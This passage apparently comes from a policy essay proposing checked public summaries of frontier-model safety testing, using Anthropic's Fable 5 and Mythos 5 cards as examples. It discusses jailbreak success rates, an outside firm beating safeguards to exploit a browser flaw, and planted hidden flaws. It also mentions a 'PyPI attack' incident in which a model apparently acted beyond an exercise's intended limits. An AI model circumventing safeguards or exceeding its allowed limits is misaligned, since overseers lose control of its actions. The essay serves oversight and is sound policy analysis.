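The summary can list the uses the developer tested, with a result for each, and the important uses it did not test. It doesn't have to cover every use. Anthropic already discloses some gaps in its testing. It acknowledges that it has limited insight into how governments use its models, which makes it harder to test for a hidden flaw that an attacker might have planted. Government departments would benefit if the summary included that statement under the heading on intended use.

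This reply is only partly convincing, because a surgeon who uses a valve outside its approved purpose usually knows it, whereas a person asking a chatbot for advice has no reason to consult a list of tested uses. The summary would mostly help the businesses and public bodies that decide where to use a model.

### Harms that have no observed rate

The SSCP has to give the probability of each risk. Nobody can measure how often a frontier model helps to cause a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and giving an invented percentage would be worse than giving no percentage.

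Verbal risk ratings are also hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic describes the risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, and as significantly uncertain. A reader can't tell how "low" differs from "very low", although Anthropic considered the difference important enough to warrant a correction. Developers could define each rating, for example by giving the range of probabilities it covers, and state what evidence would make them choose a different one.

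The summary can also give rates for events that come before a catastrophe, such as safeguards failing, but these need care as well. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private competition on Fable 5 succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, this is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15% per submission. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation treats attempts as independent and equally skilled, but real attackers learn from their failures, so the true risk could be higher.

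### Attackers read it too

A public list of a model's weaknesses could help attackers exploit them. For example, before Anthropic had installed the fix, an attacker could learn from the entry on web browsing where Fable 5 was weakest.

Anthropic published that result anyway, which suggests that it considered the danger acceptable. In general, a summary can give customers the success rate they need without giving attackers the method they need. Anthropic reports that one outside company, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt a jailbreak to the final safeguards and then used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It describes the approach only in outline, so readers learn that the safeguards can be beaten with difficulty, but not how to do it.

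Some results will still be too dangerous to publish straight away. The developer could withhold them until it has fixed the problem, and the checker could confirm that the delay is justified, much as METR confirmed the reasons for Anthropic's redactions. The summary should show that a result has been withheld. A fixed end date would help prevent the delay from becoming permanent.

### Models and safeguards that keep changing

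Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appeared on 1 September, 12 weeks after the first card. The European update cycle, in which a new complication rate can take more than a year to reach patients, would be too slow for releases this close together.

Even a single model's behavior can change after release. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release. It also warns that its standing instructions and classifiers change on a different schedule from its models, so the test results describe the system as it was in early June. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps fall back to the most recent Opus model, so when Anthropic releases a new Opus, some of the answers Fable 5 users receive change even though Fable 5 hasn't.

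The summary could name the exact combination of model, safeguards, standing instructions and fallback model that the developer tested. A new model would need a full check, as would any change that weakened a safeguard or raised a risk rating. For smaller changes, the developer could publish a dated note and leave the change to be checked in the next sample. Old versions of the summary should stay online, since a business that chose the model may later need to know what the developer had disclosed at the time.

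This would still be a heavy burden if every developer released a new frontier model each quarter. The best way to reduce the burden is to keep the summary short. A checker can trace 200 figures every 12 weeks, but probably not everything in a 300-page card.

### Too few checkers, paid by developers

The organisations that can assess a frontier model are small and already busy. METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 difficult software tasks. It thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. If these organisations also had to validate summaries, they might do less testing, and that loss would outweigh the benefit of validation.

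Validation needs different skills, however. Tracing a figure to a test record is more like auditing accounts than inventing new tests, so accounting and certification firms could do much of the work with training and a few AI specialists. The specialists would still have to handle questions such as whether an earlier version of a model is similar enough to the final one.

Deciding who pays the checkers is harder. AI regulators could collect a fee from every developer and assign the checkers themselves, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one, as European device manufacturers can. Regulators should also prevent a company from validating results from its own tests. Irregular, for example, helped run the tests in which the incidents occurred, so it would be an awkward choice to check Anthropic's description of those incidents, however honest its staff. Checkers would still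 depend on the few developers for other work, so a rule on later employment and contracts would be useful.

### A faithful summary of a weak safety case

An accurate summary of a developer's poor safety argument will also be poor. The PyPI attack is the clearest example. Before release, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its intended limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Nobody could have found the missing test by comparing the card with the file.

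But an accurate summary can make weak evidence easier to see. In one chemical weapons test, seven chemists worked on a problem with access to Mythos 5, and three worked on it with only the internet. In a test on plant disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model beat all three teams of specialists. These results are worrying, but the samples are tiny. If a summary gave the numbers, outside scientists could judge how well the evidence supports the conclusions, as researchers have done with the trials described in SSEDs.

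The summary could also include a short statement from someone who has assessed the argument itself. The assessor would need to be free to say that the evidence was accurate but insufficient. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for audits. A similar scale on the first page would help readers distinguish a check of the figures from a judgment about safety. A developer with a weak case could still release its model unless a regulator had the power to stop it.
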